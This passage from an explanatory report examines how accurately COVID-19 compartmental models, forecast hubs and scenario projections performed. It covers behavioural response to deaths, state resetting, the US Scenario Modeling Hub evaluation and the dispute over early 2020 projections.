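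Compartmental models that reset their states had the best average accuracy at both short and long horizons. Compartmental models without resetting were less accurate than statistical models and ensembles at first, but more accurate beyond four or five weeks. Only about 9% of the hub's modelling groups, roughly half a dozen, used resetting. Rahmandad and colleagues acknowledge that these teams may have been more sophisticated in other ways, and accuracy varied widely within each type of model.

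They therefore built a model of their own, from which they could remove one feature at a time. It is a version of SEIRb, the behavioural model that Osi and Ghaffarzadegan later tested on simulated epidemics. To the behavioural rule given earlier it adds a weather effect, w(t), and a second parameter for the strength of people's response, k:

β(t) = β₀ w(t) / (1 + aP)^k

The perceived death rate, P, can rise faster than it falls. The model has only four compartments and ignores age, vaccination and new variants.

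Rahmandad and colleagues fitted it to 53 states and territories on 46 dates, each time using only the data up to that date, and compared its forecasts with the hub's:

- The full model beat the median of all the models, and ranked second among individual models beyond five weeks.
- Without the response to deaths, it did much worse than that median and worse than most individual models.
- Without resetting, it was less accurate up to about eight weeks ahead but not after that.
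- Without the weather effect, it was less accurate mainly at long horizons.

This is stronger evidence than the comparison of hub models, because everything else about the model stayed the same. But the researchers already knew that deaths had come in waves when they built SEIRb, and they accept that hindsight probably helped. The data also end before the Delta variant arrived.

IHME was one of the few teams that had built such a response into its real-time forecasts. Its main scenario assumed that governments would bring back restrictions once deaths reached 8 per million people per day, or 8 deaths a day in the example region. Its model was among the most accurate at long horizons.

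A response to deaths may also explain why the constant forecast is so hard to beat. The response keeps bringing R back to about 1, where counts stay level, as the constant forecast assumes. The best models still beat that forecast 20 weeks ahead, but their lead stopped growing after about 12 weeks.

### Judging a projection whose assumptions did not come true

Many long-range predictions are projections, which *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* tells health departments to distinguish from forecasts. A projection can be wrong because of its assumptions or because of the model, and comparing it with the outcome does not show which.

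Suppose that hospitals in the example region admit 10 patients a week early in its epidemic. A modeller projects admissions eight weeks ahead under two scenarios, in which new restrictions cut contacts by 30% or by 60%. Contacts actually fall by 40%, and admissions rise to 50 a week.

| Cut in contacts | Projected weekly admissions after eight weeks |
|---|---|
| 30% (scenario) | 141 |
| 60% (scenario) | 4 |
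| 40% (rerun with the true value) | 46 |

The outcome lies between the two scenarios, but they are so far apart that this is weak evidence of the model's accuracy. An evaluator who picked the scenario closest to what happened, the 30% cut, would conclude that the model was almost three times too high. Rerunning the model with the true cut gives 46, so nearly all of the error came from the assumed cut.

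A rerun is the better test, but the modeller has to keep the original code and data and change only the inputs that the scenario specified. The true values of those inputs must come from independent measurements, such as contact surveys or vaccination records. If the modeller estimates β(t) from the later admissions and uses it in the rerun, the model will match those admissions whether or not it is right, as the exact-fit result showed. Few teams have published reruns. Mao and colleagues' test with France's actual restrictions, described earlier, is an exception.

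### The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023), the largest evaluation of scenario projections, examined 14 rounds published between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams, most using compartmental models, projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths 12 to 52 weeks ahead. The evaluation selected the scenarios whose assumptions were closest to what happened.

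Nearly every round had four scenarios, made by combining two levels of one uncertain factor with two levels of another. A round might pair low or high vaccine uptake with a less or more transmissible variant. The organisers usually chose the two levels so that the real level would fall between them, and it did for 14 of the 19 factors that Howerton and colleagues could check.

New variants were the main problem for these projections. In 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The organisers also took about five weeks to publish results after finalising the scenarios, and they cancelled one round because Omicron had appeared in the meantime.

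To separate errors in the models from errors in the assumptions, the researchers dropped all weeks after an unanticipated variant took over. For the remaining weeks, they kept only the one or two scenarios closest to what happened. This left 31% of all scenario-week combinations. The table shows how the hub's ensemble scored on them.

| Ensemble of scenario projections (Howerton and colleagues) | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
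|---|---|---|---|
| WIS relative to repeating the latest count | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Lowest and highest value in any round | 0.14 to 3.33 | 0.19 to 1.69 | 0.07 to 1.46 |
| WIS relative to the forecast hub's four-week-ahead ensemble | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |

The ensemble clearly beat a forecast of no change, though not in every round. It did worse than the four-week forecasts, as expected, since those used data only four weeks old while a projection could be many months old. However, the evaluators picked the best-matching scenario afterwards, which favored the projections.

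About one in five outcomes fell outside the ensemble's 95% intervals, rather than the expected one in twenty, so Howerton and colleagues are generous in describing its coverage as near target levels. The ensemble's coverage was still far better than that of its members, whose 95% intervals typically contained only 40% to 42% of outcomes.

Much of that improvement comes from how the hub combined the models. If one model's interval runs from 100 to 200 and another's from 400 to 500, averaging the limits gives 250 to 350, which overlaps with neither. The scenario hub averaged probabilities instead, which gives roughly 100 to 500, so disagreement between models widens the interval. From the fourth round, the hub also left out the highest and lowest probability at each value before averaging.

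The projections were poor at anticipating increases. The researchers classed each two-week change as a rise, a fall or roughly level, and the ensemble's median got 43% of them right, compared with 33% for random guessing. It identified only 24% of the rises.

Realistic assumptions did not always produce accurate projections. The scenarios for the Delta wave included a realistic range for the variant's transmissibility, yet the ensemble missed both the size and the timing of the wave. Vaccine protection faded faster than expected, and people may have taken fewer precautions during the quiet early summer. For the first Omicron wave, the assumptions were right again, and the projections were very good over three months, beating the four-week forecasts for cases and admissions. Early data from South Africa had helped the organisers set the scenarios.

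Selecting the nearest scenario was also an imperfect test. If the models were sound, the selected scenarios should have scored best, but they did in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the others, a scenario further from reality, or one that ignored the new variant, came closer to the counts, so some projections were accurate despite wrong assumptions. Howerton and colleagues suggest that rerunning the models with updated assumptions might be a better test, but they did not do this.

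After Omicron, the organisers included hypothetical new variants in their scenarios, and the evaluators treated all the later projections as valid throughout. They could not check this assumption because they had no data on how well the real variants escaped immunity. According to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, the hub published six scenarios in June 2023 covering the next two years.

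These scores don't measure the difference between scenarios, which is what many users wanted to know. The hub's projections with and without wider use of booster vaccines informed the US decision to recommend new boosters for most age groups in September 2022. Both projections could be 30% too high and still give the right percentage reduction in admissions. But only one of the two policies happens, so nobody can check the difference directly, and its reliability depends on the evidence on how well the vaccine works.

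### Did the early projections fail?

The best-known long-range projections came from the spring of 2020, before either hub had much of a record. *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) lists many that were far too high, along with some from earlier epidemics.

| Projection (Ioannidis and colleagues) | What happened |
|---|---|
| New York might need 140,000 hospital beds and 40,000 in intensive care | 18,569 patients in hospital and 4,908 in intensive care on 10 April 2020 |
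| About 3,000 US deaths a day by 1 June 2020 | 731 |
| Over 23,000 deaths in Georgia after reopening | 896 in one month |
| 3,100 to 65,000 UK deaths from swine flu in 2009 | 457 |

They argued that such errors did harm, because hospitals kept wards empty for patients who never came, people with heart attacks stayed away, and cancer treatment was delayed. They also rejected the claim that lockdowns explain the gap between projections and outcomes, noting that some models had failed to predict even the next day's deaths, which no new policy could have changed.

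Others replied that critics were treating warnings as forecasts. According to *MATHEMATICAL MODELS FOR COVID-19 PANDEMIC*, modellers had calculated the largest death tolls by assuming no interventions, and dire predictions can themselves bring the numbers down. Imperial College London's model projected 510,000 deaths without measures and 20,000 with them. Britain imposed measures, so its actual death toll is not a test of the higher figure.

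*(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, objected that critics often quote the upper limit of a range as if it were the prediction, when an upper limit should usually be too high. The post accepted that IHME's early model had serious problems but denied that it was typical. It also noted that on 9 April Ioannidis had estimated fewer than 40,000 US deaths for the season. By late June there had been about 116,000. In the full version of their article, Ioannidis and colleagues acknowledged that forecasts by one of them had failed too.

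*Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) explains that the writer Nassim Taleb thought it was a mistake to base decisions on single-number forecasts at all, given how extreme epidemics can be.

The list of failures is weaker than it looks, because most of the COVID-19 entries come from news reports, which tend to drop conditions and ranges. The hospital announced that lifting restrictions in Georgia gradually over the next month could result in over 23,000 deaths, but not that they would all occur within that month. The list also includes a public health expert's prediction in June that the US would pass 200,000 deaths in September. Ioannidis and colleagues expected this prediction to fail because daily deaths were falling at the time, but the US did pass 200,000 that September.

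Some of the failures are real, though. The projection of 3,000 deaths a day was for only four weeks ahead, and states were lifting restrictions at the time, so new lockdowns cannot explain why it was four times too high. Even the lower limit of the swine flu projection was almost seven times the actual number.

People's reactions probably reduced many of the early death tolls, but that excuses only projections that clearly assumed no reaction. A forecaster must also predict behaviour. Friedman and colleagues noted that transmission models tended to overestimate deaths because long exponential growth is rare once people and governments respond. In SEIRb, even a crude rule for that response improved forecasts.

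Unless a model is rerun with the behaviour that actually occurred, anyone can excuse a projection that was too high by saying that people changed their behaviour. Outsiders cannot rerun many of the models that shaped policy in early 2020, because the builders never disclosed their methods.
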